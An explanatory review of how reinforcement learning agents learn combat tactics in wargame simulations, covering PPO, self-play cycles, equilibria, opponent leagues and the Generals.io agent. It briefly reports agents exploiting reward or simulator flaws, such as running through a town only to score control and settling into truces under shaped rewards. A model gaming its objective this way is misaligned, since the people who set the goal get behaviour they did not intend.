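# How reinforcement learning agents learn combat tactics, and how fast those tactics can change

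## Background: tactics, doctrine, wargames and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that scored well. The method became famous through board games and video games. Researchers have since applied it to simulated combat, where one agent may fly a single aircraft or direct a dozen ground units. In the simplest version, nobody tells the agent how to flank an enemy or when to pull back, and it does either only because doing so won simulated engagements.

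Armed forces have a practical interest in agents that learn tactics. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) surveyed AI methods for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which hoped, among other things, to discover tactics that would get better results from existing equipment. A computer can run thousands of simple engagements overnight, but an army changes its tactics more slowly because people have to write, approve and teach the manuals that soldiers learn from. Comparing the two speeds requires some vocabulary from both military doctrine and reinforcement learning.

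### Tactics and doctrine

Military writers usually separate strategy, operations and tactics. At the strategic level, governments choose their aims and commit forces to them. At the operational level, commanders combine movements, supplies and battles into a campaign. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a British Army wargame of 1905 that involved both levels. Whether Britain should send an army to Belgium in a war with Germany was a strategic question, and getting that army across the Channel in time was an operational one. The Admiralty had expected the crossing to take seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, too long to stop a German victory.

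The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines tactics as "the employment and ordered arrangement of forces in relation to each other". Its example is a force that sends a smaller security force ahead of its main body as it advances to find the enemy. A tactic, then, is a way of moving and using units within one engagement. One of the simplest is to concentrate all fire on one enemy until it is out of action.

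Most learning experiments stay at this level, where the forces are already on the map and the agent has to win with them. Winning may still not count for much. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, wrote that "tactical success alone is not enough" and asked the service to put more weight on the operational level.

Doctrine is the set of written principles and procedures by which an armed force teaches its members to fight. It is valuable largely because it lets people leave things unsaid. If every soldier knows what a zone reconnaissance involves, a commander can order one in a few words, and neighbouring units can guess correctly what the others will do. Only some doctrine is binding. The U.S. Army treats tactics as descriptive, to be applied with judgment, and procedures as prescriptive. For example, a request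 for medical evacuation has nine lines in a fixed order, which soldiers must follow. The Army also warns in its doctrine primer that a force that always uses the same approach becomes predictable and gives its enemy a way to beat it, which is also a risk for learned tactics.

The main writers of U.S. Army doctrine work at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, and the Secretary of the Army approves their work through an administrative assistant. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is responsible for doctrine that covers several services, and NATO writes its own for multinational forces. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, describes writing doctrine as a process "traditionally measured in years". Tactics change faster because units keep adjusting to the enemy's reactions, and a local practice can be in wide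 use well before it reaches a manual.

### Wargames and simulations

The modern wargame dates from Prussia in the 1820s, where two officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres. In a wargame, under the UK Ministry of Defence's working definition, the players' decisions affect the course of events and events in turn affect the players' decisions. In a manual wargame, people move pieces on a map or floor, and an umpire, or dice and a table of results, determines what happens.

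The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, for example, worked from 1942 to 1945 on how to protect convoys from German submarines. Its staff wargamed night attacks and came to suspect, correctly, that the submarines were firing from inside the convoy, using the merchant ships as cover, while the escorts looked for them outside. The unit then taught new tactics to officers about to leave on escort duty.

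In a computer wargame, people make the decisions, while software keeps the map and calculates movement, detection and damage. Goodman and colleagues judged one commercial game, *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*, detailed enough to help settle combat results inside a larger military wargame. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. In a virtual simulation, such as a flight simulator, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a live simulation they operate real equipment. A constructive simulation may model each vehicle separately or group many into one unit, and it can serve as the engine of a wargame or run without human players.

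NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reserves the word "wargame" for exercises in which people make the decisions. If an automated system makes them, the exercise is simulation-assisted analysis. By that definition, much of what researchers call AI wargaming is constructive simulation in which a learned program makes the commander's decisions. A simulation can run the same battle ten thousand times with one detail changed, whereas people never play the same game twice. Reinforcement learning depends on this kind of repetition, but the agent learns the simulator's version of combat, including its mistakes. The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* makes a related criticism of the computer wargames that displaced manual ones in the 1990s, which is that players often could not see how the computer reached a result and so could not learn from it.

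### The learning loop

Suppose an infantry squad is on a map of hexagons, with two enemy squads in range and an empty town three moves away. The *state* is the whole situation at that moment, including where every unit stands, how strong each one is, who holds the town, and how much time is left. The squad's agent observes some or all of the state and picks an *action*. In this example it has nine options, since it can move to any of the six neighbouring hexagons, stay where it is, or fire at either enemy.

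The choice comes from the *policy*, the function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, perhaps 60 per cent for firing at the nearer enemy and smaller chances for the other eight. The simulator then computes the result and returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. This loop repeats until one side wins or time runs out, which completes an *episode*. After some number of steps or episodes, a learning algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that actions with good results become more probable, and the squad starts again with the updated policy.

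"Good results" needs a definition, because the best action now may pay off only later. The usual one is the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Suppose the squad can either fire now for a reward of 10 and nothing afterwards, or make two moves that earn nothing and enter the town on the third for a reward of 24. With γ at 0.9, the town is worth 0.9² × 24, or about 19.4, so the squad should head for the town. With γ at 0.5, the town is worth 0.5² × 24, or 6, so the squad should fire. Changing γ changes the better tactic even though the map, the weapons and the enemy stay the same.

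People also choose the reward, and they can get it wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) uses Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulation from the Naval Postgraduate School in California. A side gains one point for each point of damage it inflicts and loses one for each it suffers. If the map has a single town, the side that controls it also gains 24 points per phase. A side keeps control after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters. An agent that maximises this score has a reason to run a unit through the town and on to fight elsewhere. That may be sensible in Atlatl, but a commander ordered to hold a real town would want something else, and nothing in the training loop would correct the agent.

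### Many units and an opponent who adapts

An agent that controls one squad compares nine actions at each step. If it controls ten squads, it has to choose an action for each, which gives 9¹⁰ (3,486,784,401) possible combinations, and every additional squad multiplies that number by nine. The board game Go, by comparison, offers at most 361 placements per move. Goodman and colleagues estimate that *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations* has more than ten billion possible orders at a time and about 100,000 decisions in a game. A learner can't try every combination even once, so it has to generalise from the few it has tried.

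One solution is to give the agent fewer options. Black and Darken use a learned "manager" to pick one of 49 areas of the map and send three units there, while fixed rules handle the moving and shooting. Three squads with nine actions each would have 729 combinations to choose from at every step. The manager has only 49 options, and it chooses again only when its surviving units have arrived. However, the agent can no longer discover a better way to move or shoot within an area.

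Hidden information is a separate difficulty. In the Royal Navy's convoy games, players commanding escorts saw the floor through a restrictive screen, and the organisers concealed the submarines' tracks, so that the players knew no more than a real captain would. An agent in the same position has to act on an *observation*, which is only part of the state. Two situations that look identical may require opposite actions, and an enemy who has moved out of view still matters, so the policy needs some form of memory.

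A tactic that works for the squad against an opponent with fixed rules will keep working, but if the opponent also learns, each side's improvements change the problem for the other. A tactic that won nearly every engagement last week may then lose most of them today. This happens in war, and also in self-play, a method in which an agent trains against copies of itself.

### Learned, scripted and language-model agents

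Most computer opponents in combat simulations follow a script, a set of rules that people wrote in advance, and do not learn. The scripted agent in Black and Darken's experiment first compares the strength of the two sides to decide whether to attack or defend. If a unit has enemies in range, it fires at one of them at random. Otherwise it scores the hexagons it could move to by their distance from enemies and towns, and moves to the one with the best score. A programmer can read these rules, predict roughly what the agent will do and fix a mistake by editing a line. Scripts are weak in situations their author did not foresee. A learned policy may cope better there, but it consists of thousands or millions of numbers in a network, and nobody can read its tactics directly from them.

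Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. When asked for a battle plan, such a model produces text that resembles the plans and manuals people have written, and the plan is untested until someone tries it in a real or simulated engagement. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, but the reward normally depends on an answer or a completed computer task, and seldom on the outcome of a fight. Stenson reports that the Army's doctrine writers use language models to find historical examples and start drafts, and that one model based a test question on an outdated manual. A combat agent trained from scratch could not make that mistake, because it doesn't learn from manuals, but it could easily learn a manoeuvre that works only because of a flaw in the simulator.

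### Kinds of evidence

Results on learned tactics depend heavily on whether researchers study games or combat simulations. Black and Darken write that reinforcement learning has reached expert or superhuman play in several games. In combat simulations built for wargaming, they write, it had not yet surpassed people or hand-written programs, and it often did poorly as scenarios grew.

Theory can explain why repeated play should produce tactics, and under what assumptions. Strategy games offer the cleanest measurements, because the rules are exact, matches are easy to run in large numbers and strong human players are available for comparison. But combat, unlike a game, cannot be simulated exactly. Military simulators and computer wargames come closer to the problems officers care about, though agents' wins there are often against scripted opponents. Trials against people and flights in real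 aircraft can show whether a policy still works outside its training conditions, but they are expensive, so there tend to be few runs. Researchers also search for an opponent or situation that makes a trained policy fail. Finding one proves that the weakness exists, but does not show how soon a real enemy would find it.

Wartime records and official documents can show when armed forces changed their tactics or doctrine, but they rarely isolate the cause, and an official account of reform may describe plans more than actual practice. Studies of human review can measure how long people take to check a machine's proposal and how many errors they let through.

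## Theory: how repeated engagements become tactics

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for adjusting a policy after a batch of engagements. When a side has several units, the algorithm also has to determine which of them earned the result and adapt to an opponent that may also be learning. Existing theory covers learning opponents fairly well, but it covers the division of credit within a team much less well.

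### One training cycle

A PPO cycle begins with a batch of engagements. Several copies of the simulator run side by side under the current policy, and the program records every observation, action and reward. The batch can be small. In *Learning Cohesive Behaviors Across Scales for Semi-Cooperative Agents*, Sawtell, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) trained two sides of ten squads each to manoeuvre for terrain on a map of connected nodes. Each batch held 1,000 steps, and each cycle took about seven seconds on one workstation. A full training run took 4 to 24 hours.

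The program then estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better it turned out than the learner expected on average in that situation. The expectation comes from a second neural network, the *critic*, which learns to predict the discounted return from each state s. Its prediction is V(s). One step later, the program can compare the prediction with what happened:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

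Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that followed the action, γ is the discount factor, and δₜ (delta) is the surprise. Suppose the critic's estimate of the value of the infantry squad's position was 12. The squad moved towards the empty town, earned no reward, and reached a position with an estimated value of 16. With γ at 0.9, δₜ is 0 + 0.9 × 16 − 12 = 2.4, so the move went better than expected.

The critic is often wrong, especially early in training, so the usual estimate also counts later surprises:

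Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat on the A marks an estimate, and λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later surprises count. At 0, the estimate depends heavily on the value the critic assigns to the next state. At 1, it relies on the rewards that actually followed, which reduces the critic's influence but adds the randomness of every later step. If the squad's second step goes 2 points worse than expected and λ is 0.95, the advantage of the first move drops from 2.4 to about 0.7.

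The last stage adjusts the policy, in the direction that increases this quantity:

L(θ) = Êₜ [ min( ρₜ(θ) Âₜ , clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

θ (theta) stands for the policy network's internal numbers, which the algorithm is free to change. Êₜ is the average over all steps t in the batch. ρₜ(θ) (rho) is a ratio: the probability that the adjusted policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it when the agent acted. It therefore starts at 1. ε (epsilon) is a small number that the designer sets, for example 0.2. The clip function leaves ρ alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Finally, min takes the smaller of the two products.

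Without the clip, the algorithm would raise the probability of every action with a positive advantage and lower the rest, as far as it could. Suppose the squad fired at the nearer enemy when its policy gave that action a 60 per cent chance, and the advantage was positive. Raising the chance to 72 per cent brings ρ to 1.2, and beyond that point L stops growing, so raising it further gains nothing on this batch. If the advantage was negative, lowering the chance below 48 per cent gains nothing. The min matters when an adjustment has gone the wrong way. If an action with a negative advantage has become more likely, the unclipped product is the smaller one, so the full penalty applies and pushes the probability back down.

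PPO needs this limit because it reuses each batch for several rounds of adjustment. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot-control tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε set to 0.2. It fell to −0.39 without a limit, largely because of a very low score on one task. Programmers often add a small bonus for *entropy*, or randomness in the policy, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. After the last round of adjustment, the program plays a fresh batch with the adjusted policy.

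The agent learns very little from many recorded steps, because the engagement is already won or lost and no action changes much. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained only on the quarter of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Each cycle took about half as long, and the agent learned about as much per game played.

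### Two units and one target

Most tactics need several units to act together, and concentrated fire is the simplest case. In a small example, two blue units face two red ones, and each unit has 2 hit points. Every shot hits and removes 1 point, all surviving units fire at once, and each unit keeps its target until that target falls. Each red unit shoots at a different blue unit. Blue can either split its fire the same way or concentrate it on one red unit.

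| Hit points left | Blue shares a target | Blue splits its fire |
|---|---|---|
| After the first volley | Blue 1 and 1, red 0 and 2 | Blue 1 and 1, red 1 and 1 |
| After the second volley | Blue 1 and 0, red 0 and 0 | Blue 0 and 0, red 0 and 0 |
| Result | Blue wins | Draw |

Blue wins by sharing a target because one red unit is destroyed after firing only once. Blue takes three hits in total instead of four, so one blue unit survives.

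Now suppose the two blue units learn separately, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a draw. Each starts by independently picking the left or right red unit at random. Blue wins when both fire at the same target, which happens half the time whichever target a unit picks. Both choices therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the critic learns to predict 0.5, so both have an average advantage of zero. On average, training pushes neither unit toward either target, although the team would win twice as often if both fired at the same one.

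Chance breaks the tie. Suppose that in a batch of 100 engagements the second unit happens to fire left 54 times. For the first unit, firing left then wins about 54 per cent of the time and firing right about 46 per cent, so PPO makes left slightly more likely. That gives the second unit a real reason to prefer left in the next batch, which strengthens the first unit's reason in turn. In general, if the units fire left with probabilities p and q, blue wins with probability

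pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When both units fire left with probability 0.6, firing left wins 60 per cent of the time and firing right 40 per cent, against an average of 52 per cent. Left now has an advantage of +0.08 and right of −0.12, and the gap widens with every cycle. When both probabilities reach 0.9, blue wins 82 per cent of its engagements. If both units had first drifted towards the right-hand target by chance, they would have settled on that one instead. If they had first drifted towards different targets, each would have learned to move towards the other's choice until, by chance, they both favoured the same one.

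Sawtell and colleagues met this problem in their battlefield game. Their network gave each squad its own probabilities for where to move next. When ten squads stood together and two neighbouring positions looked equally good, a policy of 50 per cent for each sent roughly half the squads each way, although the agent would have done better to keep them together. All ten would go the same way only once in 512 tries on average. They added a second output, a "sticky" flag. Sticky squads at the same position all take one action, which the program draws at random from the actions they had chosen, so the group stays together but still moves unpredictably. People therefore designed part of the coordination into the action space instead of leaving the agent to learn all of it through repetition.

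### Which unit earned the reward

In the focus-fire example, both units receive the same reward of 1 for a win. A third blue unit that shoots into the air would receive it too, so after a lucky batch PPO would make shooting into the air more likely. Working out which unit's action, at which moment, deserves credit for the result is called the credit assignment problem. Repetition eventually solves it, because over enough engagements blue wins just as often whether or not the third unit wastes its shots. But each additional unit's random choices also affect the result, so it takes more engagements to isolate one unit's contribution.

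A critic that receives more information can speed this up. Suppose its input includes the second unit's shot to the left. It can then compare the first unit's options with that shot held fixed. Firing left is worth 1, firing right is worth 0, and the average under the first unit's random policy is 0.5. The first unit's shot to the left therefore has an advantage of +0.5, while the third unit's shot into the air has an advantage of 0, since changing it would not affect the outcome. The better critic reduces the noise but does not break the tie between left and right, because the second unit still fires right half the time.

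Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic may use information from every unit, as well as information no unit would have in combat. Each unit's policy uses only what that unit observes, so the critic isn't needed in combat. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, use this arrangement for two opponents rather than teammates, and give another reason for it. A learner that does not observe the other player's actions can't separate the rules of the game from that player's habits. Holeček and Lisý trained two models to predict payoffs in a modified game of rock-paper-scissors. The model that received both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the one that received only its own player's actions became less accurate than it was before training.

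Units that learn together can also come to depend on each other's habits. If one training run ends with both units firing left and another with both firing right, a team made of one unit from each run would split its fire every time. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) devised a measure of this kind of overfitting and found that it grew worse as agents could observe less of their surroundings. An armed force might therefore find that two policies that each did well in training do badly together.

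### Tactics that beat each other in a circle

Sharing a target is the better choice whatever red does. If red shares a target as well, blue draws by sharing and loses by splitting. Many tactics have no such ranking. Suppose an assault catches a flanking force on the march, a flanking move gets round a prepared defence, and a prepared defence stops an assault. Scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the player who chooses the row earns:

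| | Opponent assaults | Opponent flanks | Opponent defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Flank | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Defend | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of an agent to beat the last one. For example, version 1 might assault, version 2 might learn to defend, version 3 to flank, and version 4 to assault, which returns the agent to its original tactic after three rounds of training. A chart of wins against the previous version would show steady success because each version beats its predecessor every time, even though version 3 loses every game to version 1.

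*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that every game in a broad class is the sum of a *transitive* part and a *cyclic* part. In the transitive part, each agent has a skill rating, and the difference in ratings gives the result. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. Self-play works well on the transitive part because an agent that beats the previous version also beats all the earlier ones, but it may improve nothing on the cyclic part.

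A player can escape the circle by being unpredictable. If they choose each tactic at random a third of the time, any reply wins, loses and draws equally often, so it earns zero on average. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. If a player instead assaults half the time and uses the other two tactics a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always defends earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per engagement.

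That figure is the policy's exploitability, or how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies π = (π₁, π₂) as

expl(π) = ½ × [ (max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂)) − (min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)) ]

J is player 1's average return, which is also player 2's average loss. The first term is the highest average return that any policy for player 1 could earn against π₂, and the second is the lowest that π₁ could earn against any policy for player 2. Always assaulting has an exploitability of 1, and the equal mixture has an exploitability of 0. Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent, which is practical for small games but infeasible for a detailed combat simulation.

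PPO moves in small steps instead of jumping from one tactic to the next, but this does not remove the problem. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) studied an idealised learner that gradually favours whatever has earned most so far. If the equilibrium requires mixing all the options, as it does here, the learner's policy circles the equilibrium and keeps returning close to where it began. The average of the policies over time does approach the equilibrium, but averaging the behaviour of many neural networks is difficult, and engineers would normally deploy the latest policy.

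### Keeping old opponents

One remedy is to train against earlier versions as well as the current one. In *fictitious play*, a method from 1951, each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. The best reply to one assault is to defend, and this remains true after one assault and one defence. Flanking becomes the better reply only when defences outnumber assaults by more than two to one. As the record grows, the swings become smaller in proportion to it, and the average approaches a third for each tactic. With neural networks, the designer keeps a pool of saved policies and draws opponents from it. Many of those will be too weak or too strong to teach the learner anything. *Prioritised* sampling therefore picks the harder opponents more often but still includes the others, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent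 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Past versions of an agent make only mistakes that the agent has already learned to punish. Leagues add agents trained to find new mistakes. DeepMind (2019), which built the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, compared them to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), main agents train against themselves and all earlier agents, main exploiters look for the best reply to the main agents, and league exploiters train against everything the league has produced. An exploiter that plays poorly in general can still be useful if it has one attack that the main agent cannot stop.

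Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), calculates how often each old opponent should appear. It keeps a set of policies for each player and a table of how they score against one another. It solves the table for an equilibrium mixture of policies, trains a new policy by reinforcement learning to beat that mixture, adds it to the set, and repeats.

In the circular example, the set might begin with assault alone. The best reply is to defend, which beats assault, so the equilibrium of the two-policy table is always to defend. The best reply to that is to flank. With all three tactics in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, no reply earns more than zero, and the process stops. Simple self-play found the same three tactics in the same order, but it discarded each one when it reached the next.

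PSRO requires a lot of computation. Each new policy needs a whole training run, in which the agent may have to relearn basic skills from scratch. The table also grows quickly: 20 policies each for two players make 400 pairings, while 20 each for four players make 160,000 combinations. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) points out that most versions choose the next opponent mixture using only policies already in the set. In the worst case, the new policy beats that set but does little to reduce exploitability in the full game.

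### Regularised self-play

The other family of remedies changes the learning rule and needs no library of opponents. Perolat and colleagues add two terms to each player's reward:

r − η log( π(a) / μ(a) ) + η log( π′(a′) / μ′(a′) )

π(a) is the probability that the player's policy gave to the chosen action a, and μ(a) is the probability under a *reference policy*. The symbols with a prime are the opponent's, and η (eta) sets the strength. The player pays for favouring an action more than the reference does, and collects when the opponent does the same, so the game remains zero-sum. Say the reference gives each tactic a third. A player who assaults 90 per cent of the time then pays about η for each assault. That cost pulls the policy back as it swings towards one tactic, and the circle becomes an inward spiral.

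The spiral ends at the equilibrium of the altered game, which usually differs somewhat from that of the original game. Perolat and colleagues correct for this by making the solution the new reference and solving again, and they proved that the sequence of solutions converges to the true equilibrium. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues presented in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2022), combines a pull towards a reference policy with a limit on how far each update may move. Holeček and Lisý point out that if the reference never changes, convergence is guaranteed only to an approximate equilibrium, and some exploitability remains.

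Both forces need to weaken during training. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes training a superhuman agent for the board wargame Stratego by starting with a strong pull and large updates, then reducing both. Reducing the pull too slowly left the agent underdeveloped. When the pull was reduced too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but its policy then lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

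### The dispute over opponent pools

PPO contains rough equivalents of both forces. The entropy bonus pushes the policy towards random choice, and the clip restrains each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that ordinary PPO, with a larger entropy bonus than usual, would do as well as methods designed for games. They wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly in five games with hidden information, including versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. They then tested seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs. PPO and two similar methods performed best. A neural version of fictitious play usually did worse than those three, and PSRO did poorly in three of the games and succeeded only sporadically in a fourth.

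The researchers caution that four of the five games resemble one another, that they tested only the original PSRO out of dozens of variants, and that all runs stopped at 10 million steps, when the algorithms still seemed to be improving. But the result removed the main argument for assuming that ordinary methods must fail, and work on larger games has since supported it. Straka and colleagues reached superhuman play in Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information, by training an agent only against its current self. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports a small difference in the same direction for a card game. A PPO agent trained against its current self won 43.5 per cent of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6 per cent for one trained against saved versions of itself.

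Other evidence favours training against a population of opponents over simple self-play. Balduzzi and colleagues tested training methods on Colonel Blotto, a very cyclic game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Methods that kept a population greatly outperformed self-play. OpenAI's *Dota 2* agent trained against both its current version and a pool of past opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaStar, describes simple self-play as incapable in practice of discovering new strategies in that game. The paper predates the work on regularisation, though, and nobody seems to have rerun StarCraft II at full scale without a league.

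The Generals.io agent also kept some memory of its past, because the version that Straka and colleagues deployed was a running average of the network's internal numbers over roughly the last thousand updates. They suggest that this average may retain answers to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. After the early part of training, the averaged version consistently beat the latest one. Its lead averaged 65 rating points overall but had shrunk to 32 by the end.

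Part of the disagreement is about the agent's purpose. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of another card game, compared training recipes in a playoff among the trained agents and against four outsiders: a random player, a scripted program and two language models. One recipe, which reserved more than half of its late training games for fixed opponents, ranked first against all four outsiders but near the bottom of the playoff. A real enemy would be an outsider, with no part in the agent's training. For combat, training against a varied set of opponents may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the agent less exploitable, although one card game is weak evidence for that.

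### What the guarantees cover

The firmest results are for two-player games in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium policy that plays each side half the time cannot lose on average to any opponent. Fictitious play and PSRO's parent method approach such a policy if every best reply is exact, and regularised learning can approach it without averaging policies over training. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) extends the theory to a method closer to PPO. It proves that self-play comes close to a regularised equilibrium at some point in training, though not necessarily at the end. No comparable proof covers a large neural network trained on a finite number of games.

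The guarantee also only limits losses. Against an opponent who always assaults, the equal mixture of three tactics only breaks even, while a player who noticed the habit and defended would win every time.

The theory is considerably weaker for teams. In the focus-fire example, two blue units firing at random are already in equilibrium with each other, because neither can do better by changing alone. They win half their engagements when they could win all of them. Every equilibrium between two opponents has the same value, but an equilibrium among teammates may be good or bad, and the theory doesn't predict which one training will reach. The convergence proof of Perolat and colleagues extends to some games with many players, such as those in which every pair has exactly opposed interests, but it doesn't cover teammates who win together. Even without such a proof, the methods behind the Stratego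 agent also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a card game in which two players cooperate against a third. That result is experimental and may not carry over to a dozen units with different sensors and weapons.

Shaped rewards, which an agent earns for intermediate progress, can break the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. Sawtell and colleagues rewarded each side for holding its objectives and for moving its forces closer to them, but not for destroying the enemy. On their larger maps, the agents learned nothing without the reward for getting closer, but with it some of them stopped fighting. In one experiment, blue had a tenth of red's strength and both sides had the same position as their objective. They took turns occupying it, and blue claimed it whenever red mistimed the exchange. In another, with equal forces and several objectives, the two sides settled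 into what the researchers call "an uneasy truce". This was a reasonable solution under the researchers' scoring, but it is useless as a model of an enemy who wants to destroy the other side.

Agents learn more slowly without reward shaping. In a test by Straka and colleagues, after 24 hours of training, agents with shaped rewards were 150 rating points ahead of agents that learned only from wins and losses. After 48 hours the gap was 90 points, and the team expects it to keep shrinking. A designer with enough computing power may be able to do without shaping, but this is much harder with a slow, detailed military simulator.

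Finally, every guarantee applies only to the simulated game. Suppose the rules of the focus-fire example were changed so that two units firing at the same target got in each other's way and only one of their shots counted. Blue would then need two volleys to destroy its shared target, and by then red would have destroyed both blue units. Sharing a target would lose, while splitting fire would still draw. An agent trained under the original rule would share a target and lose every time, and nothing in its training record would indicate a problem.

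Errors about what each side knows do similar damage. Holeček and Lisý mention a dogfight simulator that gives each aircraft a complete picture of the fight instead of what its own sensors could detect, so its equilibrium is for a different game from the one real pilots play. Their own method learns a model of the game from a limited number of real interactions and then trains inside that model, which could help where interactions are expensive. The method keeps the guarantees of the underlying algorithm only if the model is ideal, and they found that the model can break down in games with a lot of chance. They also argue that a strong opponent will exploit such errors by choosing the actions for which the model is most wrong.

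## Experiments in strategy games

The strongest evidence that self-play can produce winning tactics comes from two agents described in 2026. One plays Generals.io, an online game in which two armies grow and fight on a partly hidden map. The other, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board wargame in which players cannot see which enemy piece is which. Each beat top human players after less than two weeks of training on at most 16 graphics processors (GPUs). Three projects from 2019 recorded more about how tactics developed during training.

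### Generals.io

In Generals.io, each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Players see only their own cells and adjacent ones, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and units. Bases and captured castles produce one unit every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. When two armies meet, the smaller one is destroyed and the larger one loses the same number of units. A player wins by capturing the enemy's general.

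Straka and colleagues gave their agent a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and used no human games. Such a sparse reward gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, because it moves more or less at random and rarely reaches an enemy base 17 or more cells away. The team therefore used a curriculum, a series of stages of increasing difficulty. In the first stage, the two bases were only 2 to 6 cells apart, close enough for the agent to capture the enemy base by accident. Once the agent won at least 60 per cent of 512 test games against an opponent making random moves, the distance rose to 4 to 8 cells. Three more stages brought it to 17 to 28 cells, as in the real game.

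Training took seven days on four GPUs. The published settings imply that the agent played about 40 billion turns, which would take more than 600 years at the online game's pace of two turns a second.

The researchers then froze the policy and entered it in the game's public one-against-one rankings for two months, from April to June 2026. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67. Against shimatetsu, the other of the two strongest humans, it won 32 and lost 18. (These two records include 15 games that the same frozen policy played after the two months ended.)

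The best people still won between a quarter and just over a third of their games against the agent. The agent's lead also depends somewhat on the rating method. It came first under all six settings that the researchers tried, but under one, which reflects only about the last ten games of each player, they put the chance that someone else was at least as good at 25 per cent. Speed may have helped the agent too. Each player gets one move per turn, so a fast player can't make extra moves, but a person has to think within half a second, while the agent needed about 32 milliseconds on a laptop.

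Straka and colleagues explain that the game's rules favour several familiar tactics, but they do not report how often the agent used any of them. A player can feint towards one flank and attack elsewhere, or send an army through the hidden part of the map to strike an undefended base from behind. Timing also matters, because land captured just before the 50-turn mark brings a benefit almost immediately.

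The researchers did find indirect evidence that the agent works out where the enemy base is. One component of its network concentrates on particular 3-by-3 blocks of the map. After the two sides had met, but before the agent had seen the enemy base, this component focused most strongly on the correct block in 32 per cent of turns, and was within one block of it in 79 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 1.6 and 12 per cent. An agent needs an estimate like this to attack a hidden base, but the researchers have not shown that this agent's moves depend on the component.

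All of these results come from one-on-one games. The simulator also supports teams of two, but the researchers left learning in that mode for future work. The agent commands every army on its side from a single policy, so its success is weak evidence that several separate agents could learn to fight together.

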